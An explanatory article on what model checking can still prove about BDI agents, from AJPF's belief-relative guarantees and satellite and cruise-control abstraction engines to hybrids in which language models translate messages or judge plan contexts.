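# Language models inside BDI agents: what formal verification still guarantees

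## What is a BDI agent, and what does it mean to verify one?

A BDI agent is a program that selects its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, its desires are the goals it works towards, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed the scheme in the 1980s to explain how people act on plans. Computer scientists turned it into logics and then into programming languages, which engineers have used in experimental controllers for satellites, unmanned aircraft and robots.

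BDI agents are attractive for safety work because the program stores the reasons behind each choice as data that a person can read and a tool can examine. Model checking, which automatically checks every possible execution of a program or model against a logical property, can therefore prove statements about what the agent will choose. Recent hybrids combine a BDI agent with a language model, a neural network trained to produce text. The language model may supply the agent's beliefs, write its plans, or translate speech and images into the symbols the agent reasons about, but there is no comparable proof of what the language model will do. The guarantees that remain when the agent relies on this unverified component depend first on what the older proofs established without it.

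### Beliefs, plans and the reasoning cycle

A BDI agent stores each belief as a predicate, a symbolic statement such as `fallen(anna)`. The agent "believes" a predicate, in the technical sense used here, if the predicate is in its store of beliefs or follows from that store by the agent's own rules. A percept is a predicate that the agent receives from outside and normally adopts as a belief.

AgentSpeak, a language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, gives every plan three parts:

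`triggering event : context <- body`

The triggering event is a change in the agent's beliefs or goals, such as gaining a belief (`+b`) or adopting a goal (`+!g`). The context is a condition on the agent's beliefs that must hold for the plan to apply. The body lists the actions and subgoals to carry out. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues give the example of a cleaning plan. Its trigger is the goal to clean, its context is the belief that some room is dirty, and its body has two subgoals, going to that room and vacuuming it. The agent's plans form its plan library. The library and the reasoner that runs it make up the symbolic core, the part of a hybrid that a model checker can handle.

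The reasoner works in a loop. Dennis and Farwer's *Gwendolen* describes a six-stage cycle for the BDI language of the same name, which they designed for verification. The agent picks one of its current intentions, collects the plans that apply to it, chooses one (by default the first in the list), and executes the next step, which may be an action, a change of belief or a new subgoal. It then collects percepts, collects messages, and starts again. A new percept creates an intention to add the belief instead of updating the belief store directly, so that a programmer can write plans that first consider how reliable the information is. When a percept disappears, the agent forms an intention to remove the corresponding belief.

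Contexts often refer to what the agent does not believe. Dennis and Farwer distinguish believing that something is not so from merely lacking the belief that it is so. The second condition holds whenever a search of the agent's beliefs finds no match. This follows the rule programmers call negation as failure, which treats a predicate as false when the agent does not hold it as a belief. The rule is convenient because nobody can list everything that is not the case, but it makes the agent choose the same way whether it believes something is false or has no belief about it.

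### A constructed example

Take an imaginary care robot, invented here for illustration, which nobody has built or verified. It watches over residents of a home and has two predicates, `fallen(P)` and `refuses_help(P)`, where P stands for a resident. On each round of its watch it adopts the goal `attend(P)`, for which it has three plans:

```
+!attend(P) : fallen(P) & not refuses_help(P)  <- call_help(P).
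+!attend(P) : fallen(P) & refuses_help(P)      <- ask_again(P).
+!attend(P) : not fallen(P)                    <- keep_watch(P).
```

The robot calls for help if it believes that the resident has fallen and does not believe that she refuses help. If it believes both that she has fallen and that she refuses help, it asks her again. Otherwise it keeps watch. A translator, the component that turns text, speech or images into predicates, produces both beliefs from camera and microphone input.

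Both uses of `not` are negation as failure. If Anna lies on the floor and the translator delivers nothing, the robot keeps watch, as it would if she were asleep in her chair. If she clearly says she wants no ambulance but the translator delivers only `fallen(anna)`, the robot calls for help. In a Gwendolen version, a refusal Anna spoke a minute ago would remain among the robot's beliefs only if the translator kept reporting it or a plan had stored it separately.

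### Checking every execution

A model checker takes a finite description of a system and a property written in logic, and determines whether all possible executions have the property. If an execution violates the property, the checker returns that execution as a counterexample. The properties are usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, □φ means that φ holds now and at every later moment, and ◇φ means that φ holds now or at some later moment.

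Time alone is not enough for an agent. Bordini and colleagues argue that one must verify why an agent acts as well as what it does, so the property language needs operators for the agent's internal state. Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), provides these:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | the agent believes f |
| G f | the agent has the goal f |
| I f | the agent has the goal f and has selected a plan for it |
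| A f | the agent's most recent action was f |
| P f | f is true in the environment in which the agent runs |

AJPF evaluates B using the agent language's own inference rules, so ¬B f means only that the agent does not believe f. This is again negation as failure.

AJPF builds on Java PathFinder, a checker that runs Java programs on a special virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point in a run and take a different branch. The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can run the agent's actual code, and nobody has to write a separate model of it. The engineer does have to write an environment. She reads the agent's program, lists every percept that could reach it, and makes the environment return some combination of them whenever the agent checks for percepts. AJPF runs the agent until it finishes or reaches a state it has already reached, then goes back to the last choice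 of percepts and supplies another combination. It repeats this until no combination remains.

For the care robot with one resident there are two percepts, so AJPF would follow four branches each time the robot looks. It could then prove that whenever the robot calls help for Anna, it believes at that moment that she has fallen and does not believe that she refuses:

`□(A call_help(anna) → B fallen(anna) ∧ ¬B refuses_help(anna))`

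Here "at that moment" means the whole period until the next action, because A stays true until then. If a refusal arrived just after the call, AJPF would report a violation, and the engineer would have to keep the percepts fixed between the call and the next action or reword the property.

Each independent percept doubles the number of combinations to check, and running real code is slow. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) kept to a small case, a simulated taxi on a grid with fixed obstacles. They checked that when a collision is unavoidable, the agent steers towards a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise towards a moderate-damage one. AJPF checked this for every way the environment could classify the obstacles, but did not check whether those classifications were correct.

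### The search-and-rescue robot

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the method and the reasons for it. Its first example is a robot searching for a survivor in the rubble of a collapsed building, represented as a grid. The robot moves to an unchecked square and marks it as empty if it sees nobody. It continues until it sees a person or believes the whole area is empty. It infers that the area is empty by negation as failure, using a rule that the area is empty if there is no square the robot does not believe to be empty.

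The property to verify was that if the robot believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty:

`□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))`

The environment they supplied specified little more than that the robot either saw a human or did not each time it requested percepts. It did not model rubble, the survivor's position or how the sensor worked. AJPF automatically proved the property, and also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The property language has no quantifiers, so the team wrote the second property by listing all nine squares of a three-by-three grid.

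Both results are belief-relative guarantees, meaning they concern what the agent does given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Suppose the sensor fails in the square where the survivor lies. The robot marks the square as empty, finishes its round, concludes that the area is empty and leaves the survivor behind without violating either property.

A world-level guarantee, which covers what happens outside the agent, needs more premises. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two share a square, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the human does not move. An automatic theorem prover derived from these premises and the second property that the robot will find the survivor on the three-by-three grid. The proof fails without the last premise, because a survivor who crawls from an unchecked square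 into a checked one may never share a square with the robot. Premises like these are used in assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves that a component has a property if its surroundings meet a stated assumption, and justifies that assumption separately.

### Changing what counts as safe

The usual safety property is that nothing bad ever happens, `□¬bad`. Dennis and colleagues deliberately replaced it with `□B¬bad`, which they put in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens. They changed goals in the same way, from good things eventually happening to the agent eventually believing that they have happened.

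Their main reason is that nobody can exhaustively verify the real world, which is continuous and unpredictable. One can verify the agent inside a detailed model of the world, but then the assumptions are hidden in executable code, and neither the users nor perhaps the modellers can say exactly what the proof depends on. Letting the environment return any percept at any time requires very few assumptions, and any others that a stronger theorem needs must be stated as explicit premises, such as that the survivor stays put.

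There are also practical reasons to verify the decisions separately from the physical motion. The established way to verify them together treats both as one hybrid automaton, a machine with discrete states and continuous change within each state, but the tools for this scale badly as the decisions grow complex. Separating them allows each part to be verified with a method that suits it. In many of the systems the team had in mind, engineers already trusted the control software, and the agent was taking over from a human pilot or operator. They wanted to know whether the agent would decide as a person would, given the same readings. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster connect this question to certification and say that certification methods are urgently needed.

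Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its external effects. Some statements about the system's beliefs can't be proved either. For example, a second robot lifts rubble until its sensors report that the survivor is clear. Because that report may never come, they could not prove that the robot will ever believe the survivor is free, but they could prove that it will either form the intention to free the survivor or already believe the survivor is free.

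Another loss, which is easier to miss, is that the formula and its paraphrase are not equivalent. `□B¬bad` requires the agent to believe at all times that nothing bad is happening. "Never believes that something bad happens" is naturally written `□¬B bad`, which an agent whose sensors are all dead satisfies trivially. The stronger property requires positive evidence. In another of the team's cases, a cruise-control agent, the property is `□(A accelerate → B safe)`, meaning that whenever the car accelerates, it believes its distance to the car in front is safe. If the percept `safe` never arrives, a car with this property does not accelerate.

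The care robot's condition on refusal is of the weaker kind, since the absence of the belief `refuses_help(anna)` counts in favour of calling. An engineer could instead require a positive belief, such as `accepts_help(anna)`, but then the robot would do nothing for a resident who lies unconscious. The engineer has to decide which mistake is preferable, because a model checker can verify either design.

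### Ethical choice as a verified decision

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied the same method to moral rules. They added an ethical layer to an ordinary robot controller. A simulation module predicts the outcome of each task the controller proposes, and a planner adds tasks if every proposal would let a person come too close to danger. A decision module, written as a BDI agent in Python, picks the task, and a recorder logs the reasoning. They used Asimov's three laws of robotics as the code of ethics, which put protecting humans before obeying orders and obeying orders before self-preservation. They chose the laws because they needed a familiar, strictly ordered set of rules to test against, not because they recommended them.

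In the laboratory, one small humanoid robot ran the ethical layer while a second stood in for the human and walked towards an object the experimenters had designated as dangerous. The first robot moved to intercept it, in one trial against a direct command. Its simulation misjudged travel times, so it arrived from the side instead of ahead on the path, but the other robot still stopped. The team describes only one representative trial for each setting. These trials are evidence that the layer can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

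The proof covered only the decision module. Bremner and colleagues treated the simulation's outputs as external inputs and had AJPF try every possible result: the first task is safer for the human, the second is, or they are equally safe, and likewise for the other criteria. One property for the first law was that a selected task either keeps the human out of significant danger or leaves the human in less danger than the alternative. With two tasks to choose from, each of the three laws took between 43 and 52 seconds to verify, over 1,192 states. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the run after a week.

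Verification with three tasks in AJPF became feasible only when the team constrained the environment by assuming that the comparisons are consistent: if the first task is safer than the second and the second is safer than the third, then the first is safer than the third. Each proof then took 64 to 76 hours and covered about 1.7 million states. The assumption is also needed to prove that the module eventually selects a task. Without it, AJPF soon found a counterexample, because circular comparisons leave no best task and the module selects nothing. The team sketches a proof that measured distances are consistent in this way, and points to monitors that could detect violations of such assumptions while the robot operates.

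This proof does not fully cover the robot's behaviour. AJPF verified a model that a translator program had extracted from the Python code, not the running Python. The proof also shows only that the module ranks tasks correctly given the comparisons it receives. Those comparisons come from a simulation that assumes people walk in straight lines, and from thresholds that contain ethical choices outside the rules. For example, a task counts as dangerous to the human only below a certain distance, which a programmer chose and which was 1.5 metres in most of the trials.

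### Where a language model can enter

Percepts are the most obvious place for a language model. Gwendolen obtains them through a function that the environment supplies, and a language model could sit behind that function as the care robot's translator. The coarse environment of Dennis and colleagues is an advantage here. AJPF has already examined every combination of the listed percepts, including false and contradictory ones, so the proof covers a mistaken `fallen(anna)`. The belief-relative guarantee still describes the running system as long as the model's output stays within the list. It no longer does if the model produces `unsteady(anna)`, for which no plan exists, or misspells the name, which leaves the robot with no belief about Anna. A proof that assumes a constrained environment is more vulnerable to the model's errors. Rankings based on measured distances cannot be circular, but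 a language model that compares options two at a time could well rank the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, which is the case that left the ethical layer without a decision.

New plans are different because the plan library is part of what AJPF verified. Once a language model adds a plan, the old proof no longer covers the program that is running. For example, adding a plan for `attend(P)` that calls help whenever anyone raises their voice would make the care robot's property false. Someone has to repeat the verification or show that the new plan cannot affect the result. Before language models made this problem pressing, Dennis and colleagues had already listed guarantees for agents that learn new plans as future work.

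Plan selection lies between these two. Gwendolen lets an application override the function that chooses among applicable plans, so a language model could make the choice without changing the plan library. A proof that uses the default rule, which picks the first applicable plan in the list, does not cover that agent. A proof in which AJPF branches over every applicable plan does cover it, but only for properties that hold whichever plan the model picks. Letting a model choose would change nothing for the care robot, because its three contexts exclude one another and at most one plan is ever applicable. Almost everything would change for the ethical layer, since Bremner and colleagues verified how it chooses among tasks.

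In Gwendolen, an incoming message starts a new intention, and the agent's beliefs change only if a plan changes them. If a language model first turns Anna's words into a predicate, the case is the same as for percepts. Outgoing messages raise a separate problem. In their satellite case, Dennis and colleagues proved that a satellite tells its leader it is holding position only if it believes that it is. The proof covers only the symbol the agent sends. If a language model phrases the message for a human listener, the listener may hear something else even when the agent sends exactly what its beliefs warrant. For example, `ask_again(anna)` could reach Anna as a question, or as an announcement that help is on its way.

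## How did verified agents get their beliefs before language models?

The proofs described so far start from percepts that have already reached the agent. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the BDI framework does not model perception explicitly, because it assumes that outside events arrive as beliefs. But a satellite's sensors deliver currents, voltages and pressures, so engineers have to decide which readings indicate a broken thruster. In several verified agents, they put that decision into a separate program, the abstraction engine, which turns continuous sensor data into discrete beliefs.

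### From sensor reading to belief, and from action to command

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues set out the design in *Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems* (2010). They divided a satellite's software into four engines. The physical engine contains the sensors and the ordinary feedback controllers, which correct small errors in the orbit. The continuous engine does calculations on request, such as planning a path back to the right position. The reasoning engine is the BDI agent. The abstraction engine sits between the agent and the other two, and passes data through four sets:

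| Set | Contents | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | readings from the sensors and controllers | physical engine |
| Σ | shared beliefs | abstraction engine and agent |
| Γ | abstract actions the agent wants done | agent |
| Q | questions that need a calculation | agent |

Their case study was a simulated satellite that has to keep a fixed position above the equator. Suppose one of its fuel lines ruptures. The physical engine sends the label `xthruster1`, followed by the thruster's current, voltage and fuel pressure. A conversion function called `fof` rewrites this as `thruster(x,1,C,V,P)`, a predicate that still contains real numbers. The abstraction engine then applies a rule, shortened here and put in the notation of the care robot, where `+Σ` adds a shared belief:

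```
+thruster(X,N,C,V,P) : not broken(X) & P < 1  <- +Σ broken(X).
```

A matching rule removes the belief when the pressure is above 1. The agent perceives `broken(x)` and never sees the pressure.

If the thruster is still on its first fuel line, the agent requests the action `change_fuel_line`, which goes into Γ. In a step the team calls reification, the abstraction engine turns this request into a control command that switches two valves off and two on. It also updates the shared belief about which line is in use and removes `broken(x)`. If the second line fails as well, the agent requests a redundant thruster, and the abstraction engine issues separate commands to select it, turn the old one off and turn the new one on. Questions follow a similar route through Q. The abstraction engine adds the satellite's coordinates to the agent's question, passes it to the continuous engine, and keeps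 processing readings until the answer arrives.

The team defined these exchanges with an operational semantics, a set of rules for the steps a system may take. A state consists of the four engines and the four sets, and each rule gives the conditions under which one state can follow another. For example, this is the perception rule with the unchanged parts left out:

`⟨(L, A), R, Δ⟩ → ⟨(fof(Δ) : L, A′), R, ∅⟩`

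The abstraction engine reads the converted data, which changes its internal state from A to A′. It adds the data to its log L and empties Δ. The reasoning engine R does not change. The agent can perceive a belief only after the abstraction engine adds it to Σ in a further step. In the other direction, the abstraction engine can reify an action only if the agent has placed it in Γ, and doing so removes the action from Γ. The rules fix the order of these steps but not their timing. Any engine may take internal steps in between, so the agent may lack the belief `broken(x)` for a while after the pressure has dropped.

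### The satellites in formation

Dennis and colleagues used the same architecture in *Practical Verification* for satellites that take up positions in a formation in low Earth orbit. They tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent injected hardware faults, and on physical test satellites, which they could push off course by hand. They model-checked the reasoning engine only after these tests.

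The abstraction engine made this easier. Every belief it can share appears in its code after `+Σ` or `−Σ`, so the team could identify from the code which percepts the model checker had to supply, such as `close_to(Pos)` and `broken(X)`. They left the engine out of the verification. Without thruster faults, one proof covered 33 states and took 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, they proved that, if planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. That proof covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour and 18 minutes.

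Model checking also found gaps that testing had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for a thruster that breaks after the satellite has aborted its manoeuvre, or for a repaired thruster that reports a fault again, so the team added plans for both. These were errors in the agent's reasoning, but model checking would not have caught an error in the pressure threshold, because the checker supplied `broken(x)` without using any pressure reading.

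### Cruise control

The cruise-control agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit. Its abstraction engine decides whether it has got there, using these two rules from Dennis and colleagues, again in the care robot's notation:

```
+speed(S) : speed_limit(Y) & not at_speed_limit & Y < S  <- +Σ at_speed_limit.
+speed(S) : speed_limit(Y) & at_speed_limit & S < Y      <- −Σ at_speed_limit.
```

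If the speed limit is 70 and a car's speed goes from 69 to 70, to 71, back to 70 and then to 69, the car acquires the belief `at_speed_limit` at 71 and loses it at the final 69. Neither rule applies at exactly 70, so the car keeps whichever belief it had before. As a result, it believes different things at 70 depending on whether it was speeding up or slowing down, and when speeding up it doesn't believe it has reached the limit until it has exceeded it. This doesn't affect the proof that the car accelerates only if it believes its distance is safe. Anyone who reads the two rules can still find the problem and correct it by changing `<` to `≤` in the first one.

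A version for several lanes turns distance into a predicate:

```
+car(D) : overtaking_at(K) & not car_ahead_in_lane & D < K  <- +Σ car_ahead_in_lane.
```

The engine starts with the belief `overtaking_at(200)`, and a comment in the code gives the unit as yards. The belief `car_ahead_in_lane` therefore means that a car is less than 200 yards ahead, a distance that can't be inferred from the agent's plans. Another rule removes `car_ahead_in_lane` when the sensor stops reporting a car, so the agent lacks this belief both when the road is empty and when the sensor has lost the car.

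The predicate `safe` needs more than a fixed threshold. Its definition comes from a separate verification by Loos, Platzer and Nistor, who proved that cars which respect a certain distance do not collide. Their argument considers the worst case: the car in front brakes as hard as possible, at rate B, while the car behind accelerates at rate A for its whole reaction time ε and only then brakes, at the lower rate b. If x and v stand for position and speed, and f and l for follower and leader, the follower stops short of the leader when

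`x_f + ε·v_f + A·ε²/2 + (v_f + A·ε)²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)`

If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = B = 6 and ε = 1 in metres and seconds, the gap must exceed 41.3 metres. If worn brakes reduce the follower's b to 5, the gap must exceed 58.4 metres. A program still using b = 6 would report `safe` at 50 metres, and the agent would accelerate without violating its verified property.

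Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that the goals and highway rules they had added to the agent did not stop it from obeying a safety condition that another team had verified. In their tests, the simulated environment calculated this condition and the abstraction engine only passed the result on. Their proof about the agent assumes that the calculation is correct.

### What changed after several implementations

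*Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines* (Dennis, Aitken and colleagues, 2016) reviewed three later systems: a robot arm that sorts waste, a simulated convoy of road vehicles, and LEGO robots used to introduce schoolchildren to agent programming. It recommended a simpler semantics.

None of the three had a continuous engine, so the team dropped it, along with the set Q and the rules for queries. They did not always have a single physical engine either. The robot arm, for example, used separate systems for vision and movement. The new semantics therefore has a set of input channels and a set of output channels, each as large as the application needs. An agent that needs a calculation can request it on an output channel and wait for the answer on an input channel.

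The team also dropped the requirement that the abstraction engine work with data in logical form. The original engine was itself a BDI agent, which matched each reading against its plans by logical inference. The LEGO robots responded more slowly than Bluetooth delays could explain, and the team concluded that such simple rules did not need a whole agent. In a second version they wrote the engine as an ordinary Java class, which removed the extra lag.

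These changes made the systems faster and simpler, but they also made the abstraction engine less uniform. An engineer can list every `+Σ` in a Gwendolen program, but must find some other way to establish which beliefs an arbitrary program behind an input channel can produce. The robot arm already had this problem because its vision system decided whether an object on the tray was, for example, paper or a brick. The abstraction engine only removed the objects' coordinates before passing the results to the agent. Dennis and colleagues noted that almost all their abstractions were thresholds, and hoped to replace these with methods that recognise complex events.

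### When a predicate is faithful to the world

A predicate p is faithful to a physical condition φ if the agent believes p exactly when φ holds:

`□(B p ↔ φ)`

The search-and-rescue proof used a premise of this form about seeing a human. With real sensors, such a premise must allow for error. If a pressure gauge can be wrong by up to δ, the premise can require only that the agent believes `broken(x)` whenever the true pressure is below 1 − δ and does not believe it whenever the true pressure is above 1 + δ. Between those values, the agent may either hold the belief or not. The premise must also allow for delay. The first satellite program removed `broken(x)` as soon as it had switched the valves, before any new reading. The later program waited before removing the belief, and relied on the next reading to restore it if the pressure was still low.

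Often only one direction of the equivalence matters for safety. The cruise-control agent must never believe `safe` when it is false, but missing a true `safe` belief only makes the car slow. For the care robot's `refuses_help(anna)`, the other direction matters, so every real refusal must produce the belief. A false belief that she refuses causes a different problem, because the robot asks her again when it should be calling for help.

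An engineer can check a threshold rule by reading it and testing values around the boundary, such as pressures of 0.99, 1 and 1.01. Because the rule only compares two numbers, the code and those few tests together show what it does at every pressure. Reading the 2010 satellite code as printed also reveals a slip, where the trigger calls the pressure P but the condition tests P1. The later version tests P.

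Such checks establish that the belief matches the measured pressure, but not that a thruster with low pressure is broken, since an empty tank could give the same reading. Whether low pressure means a broken thruster is an engineering question, which people can examine separately because the rule specifies which measurement stands for "broken".

### A trained classifier in place of the rule

In *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics*, Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) built an agent that gets its percepts from a learned model. The model estimates from a smart building's sensor data whether a room was occupied and by how many people, so that investigators can reconstruct events. It is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of thresholds to the data and vote on the answer. A person could read any single threshold, but nobody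 chose or wrote down the boundary between "two people" and "three people", which results from all the trees together.

The team trained the forest on 80 per cent of their data and damaged the remaining 20 per cent by deleting readings at random and simulating sensor outages. For each moment, the forest passes its estimate and a confidence score to a BDI agent written in the language Jason. The agent accepts the estimate if confidence is high. Otherwise, it makes its own estimate with symbolic plans, or abstains if the data are too unreliable. It also records the plan it used, the time, the confidence and the state of the sensors, so an investigator can retrace the decision.

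Across ten runs with different random seeds, the agent stepped in about 210 times per run and was right in roughly three quarters of those cases. In the run with seed 42, it stepped in 227 times and was right 199 times, while the forest made 133 errors. In every run, the agent's correct answers outnumber the forest's errors, so the forest must already have been right in some of the cases that Deconto and colleagues call corrections. The published table also has a column labelled as the difference between these two counts, but its values don't match that difference in any row. For seed 42, it gives 101 instead of 66. The results show that the fallback rules are often right when the forest is unsure, but not how much more accurate the combined system is than the forest alone, because the team reports no overall accuracy for either.

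Nobody has model-checked this agent. A checker could in principle try every combination of estimate and confidence, and prove that the agent never accepts an estimate it believes to be of low confidence, which would again be a belief-relative guarantee. The confidence threshold is a readable rule, although the paper does not give its value. But the confidence score comes from the forest, which can give wrong estimates high scores, particularly for damaged data unlike its training data.

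Faithfulness now has to be estimated instead of read off directly. It still has a clear meaning, because a definite number of people were in the room. Someone can count them, compare the count with the forest's outputs and report an error rate.

### Predicates without a physical boundary

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes large general-purpose models as "semantic extraction and abstraction engines", which would do the job of the hand-written rules. These models can supply predicates that no sensor threshold could define. Their reliability in doing so seems to depend partly on how well defined the predicate is.

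Two of the three models tested in *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) identified every relation correctly in pictures of toy blocks, where the predicates are clear-cut. Household scenes are harder. In *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge predicates from images, even the best models were less than 90 per cent accurate on predicates such as "next to", "open" and "reachable". They did better on "holding" and "inside", which leave less room for interpretation. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that one wrong truth value can make a robot's symbolic plan fail, and traces all the planning failures in one experiment to two related predicates, "gripper empty" and "holding".

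An engineer can make "next to" precise by choosing a distance, as the cruise-control team did with 200 yards. No such measurement exists for `refuses_help(anna)` or `distressed(anna)`. If Anna says "Oh, don't go to any trouble", two experienced carers may hear her perfectly and still disagree about whether she has refused. Test data labelled by carers would measure how often the language model agrees with them. The formula `□(B p ↔ φ)` cannot be completed for these beliefs until somebody defines φ.

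The engineer could stipulate that `refuses_help(P)` holds if P was asked directly and answered "no" within the last minute. A recording would then settle most cases, and the engineer could measure an error rate, as with the forest. But the predicate would miss a resident who shakes her head and include one who says "no" because she is confused. It would be easier to verify, but would lose part of the meaning that the engineer wanted a language model to capture.

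Even with an agreed definition, a few tests cannot settle the remaining cases in the way that tests at 0.99 and 1.01 can for a threshold of 1, because sentences do not lie along a scale. A system that correctly reads "I don't want an ambulance" as a refusal may still misread "I don't want an ambulance to come too late", which is close to a request.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends contracts for learned perception components. Each contract states the component's assumptions, operating range and confidence, and engineers make this information available in the agent's beliefs. A contract for `distressed(anna)` would also have to name the people whose judgement the model is supposed to match.

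## Which systems join a language model to a BDI reasoner, and what has been verified?

Several teams have built agents in which a language model interprets text for a BDI reasoner. The agents differ in how much of the reasoning the language model does, which largely determines what a model checker could still prove about them. In ChatBDI, the language model sits outside the reasoner and translates messages. NatBDI uses one inside the reasoner to judge whether a plan applies. In an agent from the University of Utah, the language model also writes the plans and carries out their steps.

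### Translating messages

ChatBDI adds a chat window to agents written in Jason, a version of AgentSpeak. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) designed it for existing agents whose programmers never planned for conversation with people. Jason agents exchange messages in the KQML format. Each message has a sender, a receiver, content and a performative, which is the message's type. A `tell` message gives the receiver a belief, an `achieve` message gives it a goal, and an `askOne` message requests an answer.

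An extra agent, the interpreter, stands between the person and the other agents. When the system starts, it sends each agent some new plans, using a performative that adds plans to the receiver's library. With these plans in place, the interpreter can request an agent's vocabulary, which consists of its beliefs, its triggering events and the predicates in its plan contexts. When a person types a sentence, the interpreter then works through these steps:

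1. It fetches the current vocabulary of the agent that the person is addressing.
2. It computes an embedding of the sentence and of each vocabulary item. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. It picks the vocabulary item closest to the sentence. If no item is close enough, it tells the person that the message was not understood.
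4. It gives the sentence and the chosen item to a language model, which determines the performative and rewrites the item to fit the sentence.
5. It sends the resulting message to the agent.

For example, suppose an agent in an auction holds the belief `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`. If a person writes that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December, the language model should follow the same pattern and produce `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`. When the agent sends a message to a person, the language model turns it into a sentence.

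Gatti and colleagues tested the translation of sentences into messages on a new dataset of 229 sentences from ten domains, including banking, cooking and car control. They ran small open models on a laptop at several temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

| Step | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the closest vocabulary item | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Identifying the performative | 63.6% | over 90% |
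| Producing the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Performative and content both right | 17.5% | not reported |

The last figure leaves out mistakes in finding the right vocabulary item, because the researchers gave the language model items that already had the correct predicate name in the content test. If those mistakes were independent of the others, about 14.5 per cent of sentences would pass every step correctly. Larger models would probably do better, and some of the errors are superficial. One output was wrong only in its capital letters and quotation marks, which Gatti and colleagues say ordinary text processing could often repair. Constrained decoding, which blocks any output outside a fixed grammar, could also prevent some of these errors.

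Superficial errors can still change the meaning. In Jason, a capital letter marks a variable, so `fallen(Anna)` is a statement about any resident, not about Anna. Mistaking the performative is worse. In one published error, the word "tell" in a request for information led the model to choose the wrong performative. Suppose a carer writes "Tell me if Anna has fallen" to the care robot. The robot should report what it believes, but if the model translates the request as a `tell` message, the robot could acquire the belief `fallen(anna)` and call for help. The experiment covered `tell` and two kinds of question, but apparently not `achieve`, so it provides no error rate for sentences that give an agent a new goal.

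Gatti and colleagues argue that restricting the language model to the agent's own vocabulary keeps its output coherent with the agent's logic. The restriction helps with words the agent cannot process, such as `unsteady(anna)`, but it can't establish that a predicate is true, because `fallen(anna)` belongs to the vocabulary whether or not Anna has fallen. The same team's shorter paper, *ChatBDI* (2025), acknowledges that translations may be wrong and that the system needs fail-safe mechanisms.

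The rest of their support comes from case studies in which they attached ChatBDI to a simulated household robot that fetches beer and to an auction, where a human user placed two bids and won with the second. These cases show that the connection works with agents written for other purposes. Neither case involved formal verification, and any earlier proof about either agent would need rechecking, because the interpreter adds plans to the agent's library. These plans mostly report vocabulary and handle failed messages, so they may well be harmless.

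### Judging whether a plan applies

NatBDI does not translate language into predicates. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, store the agent's beliefs as English sentences and write its plans in English with a few fixed keywords. In this format, one of the care robot's plans could look like this:

```
IF your task is to attend to Anna
CONSIDERING Anna has fallen AND Anna accepts help
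THEN: call for help
```

An ordinary BDI reasoner looks for beliefs that match the context. NatBDI instead uses natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. NatBDI treats the last two results alike, as a failure to establish the context. It compares every sentence c in the context C with every belief b in the belief base B, and the plan applies if each context sentence follows from at least one belief:

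`B ⊨ C  if and only if, for every c in C, there is a b in B from which c follows`

In an example from Ichida and colleagues, the belief that this room is called the kitchen supports the condition that the agent is in the kitchen. A programmer would otherwise have to anticipate both wordings.

The formula tests one belief at a time, so the beliefs "Anna is in bed" and "Anna's bed is in room 4" do not together establish "Anna is in room 4". False positives also become more likely as the belief base grows. If the model wrongly accepts 1 per cent of unrelated pairs of belief and condition, and its errors are independent, then a false condition tested against 20 beliefs has an 18 per cent chance of passing. The plan format has no counterpart to AgentSpeak's `not`, so a condition such as "Anna has not refused help" must itself follow from some belief, and an empty belief base would not satisfy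 it.

Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science tasks. When no plan applies, the agent falls back on a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). On a task that involved finding a non-living object, the fallback policy alone scored 0.66 out of 1, and the agent with 30 written plans scored 0.98. On a harder task, melting a substance, the score rose from 0.03 with no plans to 0.67 with 13. The researchers derived the plans from annotated solutions and nearly optimal routes, so the comparison shows how useful such instructions are, but not that the agent could find the solutions by itself.

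The choice of inference model mattered a great deal. With all 13 melting plans in place, they compared three models:

| Inference model | Accuracy on a standard inference test | Score on melting |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 82.2% | 0.23 |
| BERT | 84.6% | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 0.67 |

RoBERTa scored about six percentage points higher than BERT on the standard test, and its task score was twice as high. Ichida and colleagues explain that one wrong inference can abort a plan and prevent the agent from reaching any of the plan's later subgoals. They also warn that inference models may rely on shared words. Such a model could accept "Anna has fallen asleep" as evidence that Anna has fallen.

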